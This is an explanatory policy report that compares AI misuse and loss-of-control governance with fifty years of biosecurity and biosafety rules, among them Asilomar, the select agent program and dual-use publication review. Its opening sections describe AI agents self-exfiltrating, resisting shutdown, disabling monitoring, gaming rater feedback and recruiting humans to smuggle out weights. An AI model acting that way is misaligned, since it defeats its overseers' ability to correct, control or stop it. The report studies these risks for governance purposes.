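# Separating misuse governance from loss-of-control governance in frontier AI policy

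## What are misuse and loss of control, and what are their counterparts in biology?

Frontier AI policy is the body of laws, company rules and international commitments that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them, which carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. Much of this policy exists to prevent two kinds of catastrophe, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person or group deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its developers' and users' intentions and they cannot reliably steer or stop it. A quick way to tell them apart is to ask whether any person intends the harm. A hacker directing an AI agent to attack a water utility is an example of misuse, because the hacker intends the harm. If an agent copies itself to outside servers unprompted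 and keeps running after its developer tries to shut it down, that is loss of control, because no person intends any resulting harm.

Misuse and loss of control are similar to two risks in biology. A pathogen can reach the public because someone releases it on purpose or because a laboratory makes a mistake. Governments and scientists have governed these risks for about fifty years, sometimes with separate rules for attacks and accidents and sometimes with one policy for both. AI policy doesn't have a record that long, which is the main reason to look at biology's.

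### Sorting AI risks by intent

Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers, uses intent to organize its safety research. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide severe harm from advanced AI into four areas. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. They plan for a system that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.)

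| Area | What happens | What drives the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the AI system to do harm that the developer does not want | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly does harm that the developer does not want | The AI system is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The AI system does harm without realizing it | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Harm grows out of the dealings of many people, organizations or AI systems, with no single one at fault | Incentives, culture and the like |

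Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because defenses against a bad human actor differ a good deal from defenses against a bad AI actor. A developer tries to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad human actors by training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching for people trying to get around the refusals, and limiting the riskiest models to vetted users. It also guards the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone with a copy can run and modify the model.

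To guard against a misaligned model, the developer first tries to train the problem away, which takes oversight good enough to catch behavior that only looks fine. In case training fails, engineers also borrow a method from computer security. They treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does. Developers restrict access to prevent misuse too, but in that case they limit which people can use the model.

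Neither mistakes nor misalignment involves a human who intends harm. They differ in whether the system "knows" that it is doing something its developer did not want. An agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line because it has no idea that the line needs maintenance. A system that gives its overseers a convincing answer it knows to be wrong is misaligned. Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly enough to include something like a learned instinct, so the boundary is not sharp. Their plan leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works fairly well when there is no adversary. It also leaves out structural risks because these often call for new norms or institutions, which a single developer can do little to create.

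Loss of control has no row of its own because Shah and colleagues treat it as a concrete type of harm, like a cyberattack, while their four areas describe how harm comes about. Misalignment, broadly an AI system's tendency to pursue aims its developers did not intend, is one cause of loss of control. It can also occur without loss of control, as when operators notice a misaligned system and switch it off.

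*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes two ways misalignment can arise. First, developers may give a model a goal that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, AI systems that learned from people's ratings of their answers became better at persuading the raters without getting more answers right. Second, a model may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

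### Active and passive loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems coming to operate "outside of anyone's control", with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. An agent that ignores its instructions for an afternoon before engineers shut it down falls well short of that. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adopts the same definition because it narrows the scope to catastrophes. The definition probably suits emergency planners better than people who write rules for prevention, who will also want to know about smaller incidents. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports no common, clear definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries, although lawmakers in California and regulators in the European Union already use the term.

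The newest edition of the safety report also separates active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, an AI system undermines human control by concealing what it does, disabling monitoring or resisting shutdown. In the passive kind, the system may do none of these things, but people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control, as would happen if officials approved thousands of machine-drafted rulings without reading them. Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter on loss of control to the active kind and discuss some similar passive scenarios under risks to human autonomy.

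On their account, active loss of control occurs only if a system has capabilities that could undermine control, is inclined to use them that way, and operates in a setting that gives it the chance. People choose the setting. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks, whatever the two models' capabilities and inclinations.

### Two cases that blur the line

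Asking who intends the harm works less well when a person and an AI system both contribute to it. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights. They call this a combination of misuse and misalignment, and expect that developers will do best to apply the defenses for each. They leave defenses specific to such combinations to future work.

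In the second case, a person instructs a system to escape control. Bengio and colleagues list several possible motives. The person may be malicious, may believe that the world would be better with less human control over AI, or may have a strong emotional attachment to AI systems and want to lift the restrictions on them for ethical reasons. The malicious version is misuse if classified by intent but loss of control if classified by result. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind seem to treat it as misuse, since they count only "unintended" active loss of control as misalignment. Someone who acts out of sympathy for the system is harder to classify, because they intend the release but may sincerely expect no harm from it.

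*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which surveys how researchers frame the problem, lists intentional and unintentional loss of control as separate possibilities. Intent distinguishes the causes, but the same disaster can result from either. This matters for policy because a rule that stops people from ordering an AI system to escape may do nothing about a system that tries to escape unprompted.

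### Biosafety and biosecurity

Biologists distinguish biosafety from biosecurity. Biosafety means measures that prevent accidental infection with, or release of, dangerous biological material. One example is the rule against sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth. Biosecurity means measures that prevent the theft, diversion or deliberate release of dangerous biological material or knowledge. A company that makes DNA to order practices biosecurity when it checks whether a requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

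Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, describes deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents as parallel pathways. A malicious actor and a well-meaning scientist both start with an idea, gather information, acquire materials and handle them in a laboratory. The pathways differ at release, which is deliberate in one and a breach of containment in the other, but the germ may then spread in the same way. Some safeguards therefore work on both pathways and others on only one. Surveillance for new outbreaks helps with both by detecting them early, but it can deter only attackers, who may give up if they expect to fail or get caught. Batalis advises policymakers to identify which pathway they mean to block before they choose a tool.

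The overlap in the early steps also causes the dual-use problem. Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results could also be used to do harm. Batalis explains that the underlying science is the same whatever the purpose. Scientific papers make that science easy to reuse, because they include step-by-step protocols and lists of materials and suppliers so that other people can repeat the work.

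Biosecurity corresponds to preventing misuse of AI, and biosafety corresponds to preventing loss of control, though a pathogen has no aims and does not plan how to get past a barrier.

### Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines

A dispute in the early 1970s over recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms, strongly influenced modern rules for laboratory accidents. Many of the biochemists and geneticists who entered the new field had little training in handling germs. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls viruses on open laboratory tables and workers drawing up cultures by mouth, with a cotton plug in the pipette for protection. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing experiments that might have put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The microbiologist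 Robert Pollack telephoned to object, and Berg later dropped that part of the work. In 1974 Berg and other leading scientists publicly asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments until the hazards could be discussed at an international meeting.

That meeting took place at the Asilomar conference center in California on February 24–27, 1975, with 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media. The participants agreed that most of the research could go ahead with barriers to contain it. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* rests on two principles: scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. It describes four levels of containment. At the lowest, nobody eats or smokes in the laboratory and everyone wears a lab coat. At the highest, workers pass through air locks,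 change their clothes and shower on the way out, and filters or incinerators clean the exhaust air. The participants considered biological barriers even more important, meaning bacteria and viruses weakened so that they can't survive outside the laboratory.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of biomedical research, turned these ideas into rules in June 1976. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) graded laboratories from P1, an ordinary room with open benches, to P4, a sealed facility for the most dangerous work. The guidelines banned some experiments and any deliberate release of organisms into the environment. They focused on protecting laboratory workers, who were the most likely to be infected and to carry a germ out of the building. Researchers who broke the rules risked losing their NIH funding, but the rules did not cover research that NIH did not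 fund.

These containment measures depended on investigators who wanted them to work and who assessed the hazard, chose the matching containment level and followed the procedures. Someone who intended to release an organism would do none of this, and the organizers of Asilomar did not claim otherwise.

The organizers of the Asilomar conference deliberately left weapons out of the discussion. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) recounts how David Baltimore, speaking for the organizers, opened the conference by calling recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, then said that "this meeting is not designed to deal with that question." One of the conference's working groups had just written that military use was perhaps the greatest hazard of all, and wanted the final declaration to call for a ban by treaty.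 The organizers kept that passage out. The participants instead adopted a substitute from Berg, which addressed containment rather than military use and said that some experiments should not take place with the containment then available.

The published statement does not mention weapons. Its list of experiments to postpone includes work with highly pathogenic organisms and toxin genes, which a weapons maker might well want, but on the grounds that existing safeguards could not contain them. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists five subject areas for the program, which include ethical and legal concerns but not weapons.

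NIH's draft environmental impact statement on the Guidelines discussed deliberate misuse in a single paragraph, headed "Possible deliberate misuse". NIH called discussion of sabotage hypothetical. On biological warfare, it quoted a letter from the US arms control agency, whose lawyers held that the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibited making recombinant DNA for weapons. The treaty had come into force on March 26, 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that individual scientists organized the conference, while nation states organized the treaty.

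So the scientists set weapons aside almost completely, and officials could reply that a treaty covered them. The treaty worked poorly, since according to Cobb the Soviet Union, a signatory, had begun a weapons program using recombinant DNA even before Asilomar. This is weak evidence for a single set of rules, however, because an American funding agency could not have enforced its guidelines in a Soviet weapons laboratory.

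### Three kinds of control

Containment means physical or technical barriers that keep a pathogen or an AI system inside its intended environment. Examples are a P4 laboratory and a test computer with no internet connection. Two other kinds of control matter as much in the current debate.

Access limits are rules on who may hold a dangerous material or use a powerful AI model. US law allows only registered laboratories and vetted people to hold certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Similarly, an AI developer might offer its riskiest model only to customers it has vetted. Publication review means checking research for dangerous content before publication, with the option to edit, delay or withhold it. AI developers face similar choices about releasing papers, training data and model weights to the public.

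In biosecurity, access limits and publication review are meant to stop people who would use what they obtained to do harm. Containment is useful even when there is no such person. In practice, these categories overlap. The Asilomar statement restricted even low-risk laboratories to their own personnel, purely for safety, and a locked door keeps out both thieves and bystanders. But a laboratory accident can happen without a thief, and a misaligned AI system may cause harm without a malicious user. Do controls designed to stop bad actors help, do nothing or do harm when no bad actor is present?

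## Did limiting who may handle dangerous pathogens also prevent accidents?

The US select agent program is the closest thing biology has to a test of this. Congress set it up to keep certain pathogens and toxins away from terrorists, but laboratories must also report accidents to it, and the reports go back to 2003. They show that accidents with these agents seldom make anyone ill. The reports are much weaker evidence that vetting is the reason, because the program also imposes ordinary safety rules on the same laboratories, and vetted people still have accidents.

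### Mail-order plague and the anthrax letters

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. Harris lived in Ohio, had trained in microbiology and had links to Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. He used a forged letterhead to pass his home off as a laboratory, and the supplier shipped him three vials. Its staff grew suspicious when he called to complain about the wait and described the experiments he planned. Police found the vials, unopened, in his glove compartment. Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, notes that no law then prohibited anyone from acquiring plague.

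Stephen Morse of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, co-chaired the committee that worked out a remedy. Congress adopted it in 1996, and from April 1997 any laboratory that sent or received a listed agent had to register with CDC. The rule also required trained staff and suitable facilities, and it incorporated the government's standard biosafety manual. So a law against terrorism included safety requirements from the beginning. It did not cover laboratories that kept listed agents without sending or receiving them.

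That gap became obvious in the fall of 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to two news organizations in New York and to two US senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. FBI agents asked CDC which laboratories held the Ames strain, the variety in the letters. According to Morse, CDC's list was probably incomplete because a laboratory that had not transferred anthrax since April 1997 had never needed to register.

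Congress responded with two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent or toxin without a peaceful purpose. It also barred fugitives, people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs, people in the country unlawfully and other "restricted persons" from handling select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 extended the registration requirement to possession and use, and authorized officials to inspect laboratories.

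### How the rules work

The program is based on a list of agents that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. The health and agriculture departments choose the agents and review the list at least every two years. It includes anthrax, Ebola, smallpox, ricin and foot-and-mouth disease.

A laboratory that wants to hold a listed agent must register, regardless of who funds its research. The other main federal controls on risky biology apply only to federally funded work, as Batalis notes. In its application, the laboratory lists the agents, the people who will have access to them, the rooms and the planned experiments. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, which the laboratory must normally renew every three years. The FBI checks people's records against the restricted categories, and each person's approval also expires after three years.

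A registered laboratory must keep an inventory and get permission before it transfers an agent. A few experiments, such as giving a listed agent resistance to a drug, need separate approval. Inspectors may arrive unannounced, and they check biosafety as well as security. If they find serious problems, the program can suspend or revoke the registration, refer the laboratory to investigators who can seek fines, or notify the FBI. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, 230 organizations were registered and 8,902 people had approval at the end of that year. Program staff carried out 196 inspections during the year and suspended no registrations.

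The last requirement is to report every theft, loss or release. According to HHS OIG's *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), a study by the health department's inspector general, a laboratory must alert CDC within 24 hours and send a full report within seven days. A loss is any failure to account for an agent, including a clerical one. A release can happen entirely inside the building, such as when an infected animal scratches a worker or someone spills a culture outside a safety cabinet. Hospital and diagnostic laboratories that find a listed agent in a patient's sample must report releases too, even though they are not registered.

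### Outsiders

The rules close a gap that someone like Harris could exploit. A supplier may now ship plague only to a registered laboratory and only after the program approves the transfer, so someone with a forged letterhead would also have to pass a site inspection. Morse cites a compilation by the researcher W. Seth Carus in which legitimate suppliers and theft accounted for more than half of the known cases of criminals and terrorists acquiring biological agents.

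The rules do less about the remaining routes. Many select agents occur naturally in the United States and elsewhere, and a person with some microbiological training can isolate them from soil or sick animals. Morse accepts this criticism, though the rules still let prosecutors charge anyone caught with an unregistered culture. Genetic synthesis is another route. The program covers synthetic genetic material that can produce a listed virus, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal analysis, identifies the program's focus on whole genomes as a key limitation.

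It is hard to tell how many attackers the background checks have stopped. In 2024 the FBI identified 18 applicants as restricted persons, in line with the 10 to 30 a year of the previous decade. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions and three used illegal drugs. None was restricted for ties to terrorism. Some terrorists may never have applied because they expected to fail, and the count doesn't include them.

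### Insiders

The Justice Department closed the anthrax case in February 2010. It concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing their case, so no court tested the evidence. Part of that evidence concerned a flask of Ames spores, labeled RMR-1029, stored in a laboratory at the institute. In the days before the letters could have been mailed, Ivins worked alone in that laboratory late at night and on the weekend more than he had before, according to the investigative summary quoted in Federal Times' *FBI closes file on anthrax mailings; says Ivins acted alone* (2010).

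At the FBI's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed the laboratory science. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) confirmed that the letters contained the Ames strain. It found the genetic evidence consistent with an origin in the flask, but weaker than the Justice Department had stated. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and investigators had not rigorously explored this. The flask also could not have been the immediate source, because someone would have had to grow at least one more batch from it. The committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It took no position on anyone's guilt and did not review the rest of the criminal investigation. The Justice Department and the FBI replied that they had identified Ivins from the investigation as a whole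 rather than from the science alone.

If they were right, almost any access rule would have let the attacker in, because handling anthrax was his job. A check of criminal records cannot detect what someone intends to do. The need for a further batch also shows why a lack of reported thefts is weak reassurance about insiders. Because bacteria multiply, an insider needs only a speck of culture, and a count of vials may never reveal that it is gone. Some laboratories did not even have reliable counts. In an earlier audit of 11 universities, HHS OIG found serious security weaknesses at every one, and at least half had inadequate procedures for identifying people barred from access.

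Officials eventually wrote rules for insiders. After a presidential order in 2010, a federal panel picked 13 agents with the greatest potential for deliberate mass harm, now known as Tier 1. Laboratories that hold these agents must assess people's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards. They must also train staff every year to recognize suspicious behavior. They must restrict entry outside business hours, a rule that is directly relevant to the pattern the FBI described. Tier 1 laboratories must also enroll workers in an occupational health program, which helps mainly with accidents.

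### Accident reports

Three CDC officials, Henkel, Miller and Weyant, gave the first public accounting after the 2002 act, analyzing reports from 2004 to 2010. CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013) and Morse both summarize their results. The table shows these results beside the program's figures for 2024.

| | 2004–2010 (seven years) | 2024 (one year) |
|---|---|---|
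| Reports of theft | 0 | 0 |
| Reports of loss | 88 | 9 |
| Reports of release | 639 | 273 |
| Infections linked to releases | 11 | 0 |
| Deaths linked to releases | 0 | 0 |

In most of the reported losses, no pathogen was actually missing. Henkel and colleagues confirmed only one loss in 3,412 transfers, a fungus sample that disappeared in transit. The FBI concluded that it had been destroyed at a commercial shipping facility. Of the nine losses reported in 2024, eight resulted from faulty records, and the laboratory recovered the agent in the other.

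None of the 11 infected workers passed the disease on. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that, since 2003, work in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and caused no reported illness among the general public. That is a good record on the outcome that matters most.

### The government laboratory incidents of 2014

Three incidents in 2014 nevertheless showed that access limits can do little to prevent some mistakes. In June, a CDC laboratory in Atlanta that specialized in bioterrorism treated anthrax samples with a chemical to kill the bacteria, then passed them to colleagues in less protected laboratories. Some of the bacteria may have survived. Dozens of employees may have been exposed, and many took antibiotics, but nobody fell ill. CDC's inquiry found that the scientists had used a method not shown to kill the spores reliably, had worked without an approved written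 plan, and had used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have been enough.

The following month, CDC disclosed that its influenza laboratory had contaminated a fairly mild bird flu sample with the much deadlier H5N1 strain and shipped it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory. Researchers there discovered the problem after their chickens died. Also in July, workers clearing out a cold storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. CDC grew live virus from two of them. International agreement allows only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to keep smallpox.

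Background checks could not have prevented any of the three incidents. The CDC scientists were authorized to work with dangerous agents, and a criminal record check could not have predicted that they would choose the wrong chemical or contaminate a culture. A validated method for killing spores, or a test confirming they were dead before anyone moved them, could have prevented the anthrax incident. The smallpox case is different because it involved a failure of inventory, which serves both security and safety. A thief could have taken the vials unnoticed, or a cleaner could have broken one. Registration could not guard against either, because it relies on laboratories knowing what they have, and nobody knew about these vials.

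The incidents drew Congress's attention and helped prompt a pause that October in federal funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

### What the counts can and cannot show

The totals are not a reliable measure of safety trends because they also reflect changes in reporting. Reports rose from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010, and Henkel and colleagues attributed the increase mainly to outreach and new guidance that taught laboratories what to report. In 2017 officials revised the form again to clarify what counts as a loss or release. At the army institute where Ivins had worked, the rate of incidents in maximum-containment laboratories rose from 0.054% of entries in 2010 to 0.261% in 2011 because managers had started to count pinholes and small tears in the outer layer of gloves.

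The data also lack a proper comparison group. The counts begin after the rules did, and they leave out laboratories that work only with unlisted germs. Henkel and colleagues compared the infection rate in registered laboratories, 1.6 per 10,000 approved workers a year, with illness rates of 15.9 to 22.3 per 10,000 workers in scientific research and development overall. But the first rate covers only infections from select agents, while the second covers all occupational illnesses, so the gap is weak evidence about what the rules achieved.

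In 2024, laboratories gave medical checks or treatment to 945 people after releases, and 876 of them worked in unregistered laboratories. Vetting probably explains very little of the difference between registered and unregistered laboratories. A hospital technician may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learn days later that it contained *Brucella*, a listed bacterium. Researchers in a registered laboratory know what they are handling, and about three-quarters of registered organizations have approval to work at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. The numbers are therefore consistent with the view that identifying hazards and working behind barriers protects people, but they can't separate those effects from the effect of deciding who may enter.

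Other things being equal, access limits could reduce accidents such as needlesticks by reducing the number of people who handle dangerous agents. Morse counted more than 400 registered facilities and 13,171 approved people at the end of 2012, far more than in 2024. It is unclear how much of the decline the rules caused, because laboratories also withdraw when their research changes. The three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents.

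The choice of agents limits the safety benefit too. Officials chose agents for the original list partly by whether countries had already turned them into weapons. Tuberculosis is not on the list, although the classification Morse reproduces puts it in the same hazard group as anthrax for laboratory workers. Germany instead passed no new biosecurity law after 2001 and relied on biosafety laws that date back to 1900. It regulates staff or facilities for every agent in the two highest hazard groups, and requires something like a security clearance for the highest. The German rules cover more agents than the American list, but Morse gives no accident figures to show whether they work better.

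### The cost to research

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and Casman published the main attempt to measure the cost in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2002 act, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unregulated bacterium, as a control. Morse reports their figures for papers per million dollars of research funding:

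| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 |

Dias and colleagues concluded that select agent research had become two to five times as expensive. Some of that increase was unrelated to the rules, since output per dollar also fell by about a third for the unregulated bacterium. Morse also objects that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals and high-containment experiments, or the growing share of salaries that universities charge to grants. These are good reasons to doubt the exact multiple, but they don't show that compliance was cheap. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on required security upgrades.

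Other predicted damage did not appear. The total number of papers rose along with funding, and CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports no mass exodus of US scientists and no sign that a few institutions had become gatekeepers. However, many new researchers soon left the field, and international collaboration on anthrax declined. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents. The extent of the harm to research is uncertain, and nobody has weighed it against the accidents prevented, because there is no count of them.

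### Secrecy and fear of reporting

Security concerns gave agencies a reason to withhold accident records. A public list of which laboratory holds which pathogen would help a thief, and the 2002 act prohibits the responsible agencies from disclosing notifications of thefts, losses and releases under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request government records. The act requires an annual report to Congress, but the public obtained many of those reports only by requesting them. After one such request, CDC (2017) released 38 pages, some only in part, covering every year from 2003 to 2015. The conservative group Judicial Watch also obtained the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) by request.

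Some accidents reached the public through the press. Claims Journal's *Report Finds Accidents at Nation’s High-Risk Biolabs Increasing* (2007) describes leaks of contaminated waste, dropped cultures and a shipment of plague bacteria that went missing in 2003 on its way to a US military institute and turned up in Belgium. The Federal Select Agent Program published its first public annual report in June 2016 (CDC, *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released*, 2016), more than a decade after it began collecting notifications. The annual reports now give totals and common causes, but they don't say which laboratory had which accident, so outside safety researchers still can't use them to work out why one laboratory does better than another.

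Fear may also lead laboratories to leave some accidents unreported. HHS OIG found that 201 of 275 registered organizations had reported no theft, loss or release from 2013 through 2015, and CDC worried that some of them were underreporting. OIG then surveyed 21 organizations, and eight said that fear of negative consequences, such as punishment or a damaged reputation, was or could be an obstacle to reporting. One asked the program to "decriminalize" the process, which it felt treated laboratories as guilty from the start. OIG found no evidence that any of the 21 had hidden an incident, but the sample was small and OIG did not verify the answers.

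A scientist's needlestick injury is reported on the same form as a laboratory's loss of a vial of plague. Joseph Kanabrocki, a biosafety expert at the University of Chicago, told CIDRAP News that he favored separating occupational exposures from thefts and losses, partly because it would encourage people to report. This is a specific reason to treat accidents and attacks differently, and acting on it doesn't require separate laboratories, inspectors or inventories.

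### Measures that serve both aims

GovAI, an AI policy research organization, argued in 2026 that the debate over AI and biology focuses too much on deliberate misuse. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will let more people attempt advanced biological work, including hobbyists and staff at poorly funded laboratories who mean no harm but lack safety training. More experiments by less experienced people could cause more accidents. GovAI accepts that accidents usually do less damage than attacks and that targeted measures against attackers are still necessary, but it presents biosafety as a foundation for biosecurity.

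Its central claim is that many measures reduce the risks of both misuse and accidents. Tracking materials makes theft harder and ensures that people know which hazards they have. Safety training, reports of near misses and physical containment mainly prevent accidents, but they also make unauthorized work easier to notice.

The select agent record provides a strong case for tracking materials. The smallpox vials found in 2014 could have caused harm through misuse or accident, and inspectors or laboratories still find stock outside the inventory, as they did twice in 2024. Training people outside the registered system also looks worthwhile, because many of the exposed workers are in diagnostic laboratories. GovAI's claim that controlling personnel access lowers accident risk has weaker support. GovAI reasons that such controls admit only properly trained people, which is true of a rule that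 tests competence, but an FBI records check does not test it.

GovAI's first proposal would address this problem by making biosafety certification a condition of access to AI models with sufficiently dangerous biological capabilities. Users would have to show evidence of safe practice as well as a legitimate purpose. The 1997 transfer rule similarly required trained staff and adequate facilities. GovAI also proposes a central registry of incidents and near misses involving AI and biology, built on systems such as the select agent program's. If the registry inherits that program's confidentiality and its reputation for punishment, the people with the most useful mistakes to report may not report them. GovAI's remaining two priorities are getting insurers, funders and investors to consider biosafety standards, and setting containment rules for automated laboratories, including conditions under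 which an experiment must stop until someone reviews it.

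## Did reviewing biology papers before publication reduce either risk?

Background checks and locked freezers don't stop an attacker from learning how to make a germ more dangerous by reading a published paper. After 2001, American scientists and officials began to check some papers, and later some research proposals, for information an attacker could use. They almost never withheld anything, so there is little evidence on whether withholding would have prevented an attack. There is a better case that review reduced the risk of accidents, although that was not its main purpose. The biggest dispute over publication led researchers to pause their experiments and officials to set safety conditions for funding more of them.

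### From the Fink report to a federal policy

In early 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that they had made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Some people worried that the same technique would work on smallpox. The anthrax letters that fall made such worries much more urgent. In early 2003, a group of 32 journal editors, most of them American, made a voluntary agreement to modify or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits.

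The most influential proposal came from a committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink. The Fink report, formally the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), found that existing rules for genetic engineering might protect laboratory workers and their surroundings but did not address misuse. This was the gap that the organizers of Asilomar had left when they set weapons aside. The committee wanted experts to review seven kinds of "experiments of concern" before scientists carried them out, or at least before they published them in full. These were experiments that would:

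- defeat a vaccine
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- help a pathogen spread
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- help turn an agent or toxin into a weapon

Most of these changes would also make an accident worse, since a germ that spreads more easily does so however it gets out. But the committee chose them because they could be misused.

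The committee proposed that institutional biosafety committees, the local panels that NIH already required for recombinant DNA research, do the first review. Researchers would mark on the usual form whether their project fell into one of the seven categories. The committee preferred to catch problems early because scientists often share results with colleagues and at conferences long before they submit a paper. It left review before publication to scientists and journals. A 1985 presidential directive required the government to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify whatever it needed to control. The committee feared that a vaguer category of "sensitive but unclassified" research would discourage scientists from working on defenses against biological weapons.

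The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004, as the committee had recommended. The board advises federal agencies on dual-use research. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that it has no legal power to stop a paper or order changes.

Journals flagged very few papers. Rappert (2014) collected the available counts in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* Of 16,000 manuscripts in a sample from the American Society for Microbiology's journals, three went to extra biosecurity review. The Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as having dual-use potential, and rejected none of them for that reason. Rappert finds these numbers remarkable because the US had spent billions of dollars on biodefense research, much of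 it the sort most likely to raise concern. There may have been few dangerous papers to find, but scientists also had little training in spotting misuse, and the board's guidance did not explain how to weigh a hypothetical attack against a hypothetical cure.

The counts may also miss some effects of review. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2014) reports that editors had several times persuaded authors to remove or change details. Those edits could have made an attack harder, but outsiders can't tell without knowing what the authors took out.

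In March 2012, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* gave federal agencies a formal oversight process. It defines dual-use research of concern as life sciences research with foreseeable results, whether information or physical products, that "could be directly misapplied" to seriously endanger public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The policy adapted this from an earlier NSABB definition, which said "directly misapplied by others". It dropped "by others" but kept the focus on misuse, since it covers the agents with the "greatest risk of deliberate misuse". The definition doesn't address the risk that a scientist catches a disease during an approved experiment, because that involves no misapplication.

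The policy asked agencies to look for projects that involved any of 15 select agents and could produce any of seven effects, much like those on the Fink list. If a project qualified, the agency had to weigh its risks and benefits and draw up a plan to reduce the risks. The plan could change the experiment, add biosafety or biosecurity measures, or settle how the researchers would announce their results. If that was not enough, the agency could request voluntary edits, classify the work or refuse to fund it. The policy therefore provided for safety measures only in projects that someone had first identified as open to misuse.

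### The dispute over two bird flu papers

While officials were preparing this policy, NSABB faced its hardest case yet. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people and did not spread easily between them, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his group had made a version that could spread among mammals, as *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts. It passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had separately made another such virus. NIH had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

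The US government asked NSABB to review the manuscripts, and in December 2011 NIH announced the board's unanimous advice. The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also recommended that the researchers explain the benefits for public health and the precautions they had taken. The government planned to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them, according to official statements reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). In an article explaining their decision, the board's members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and compared the moment to Asilomar.

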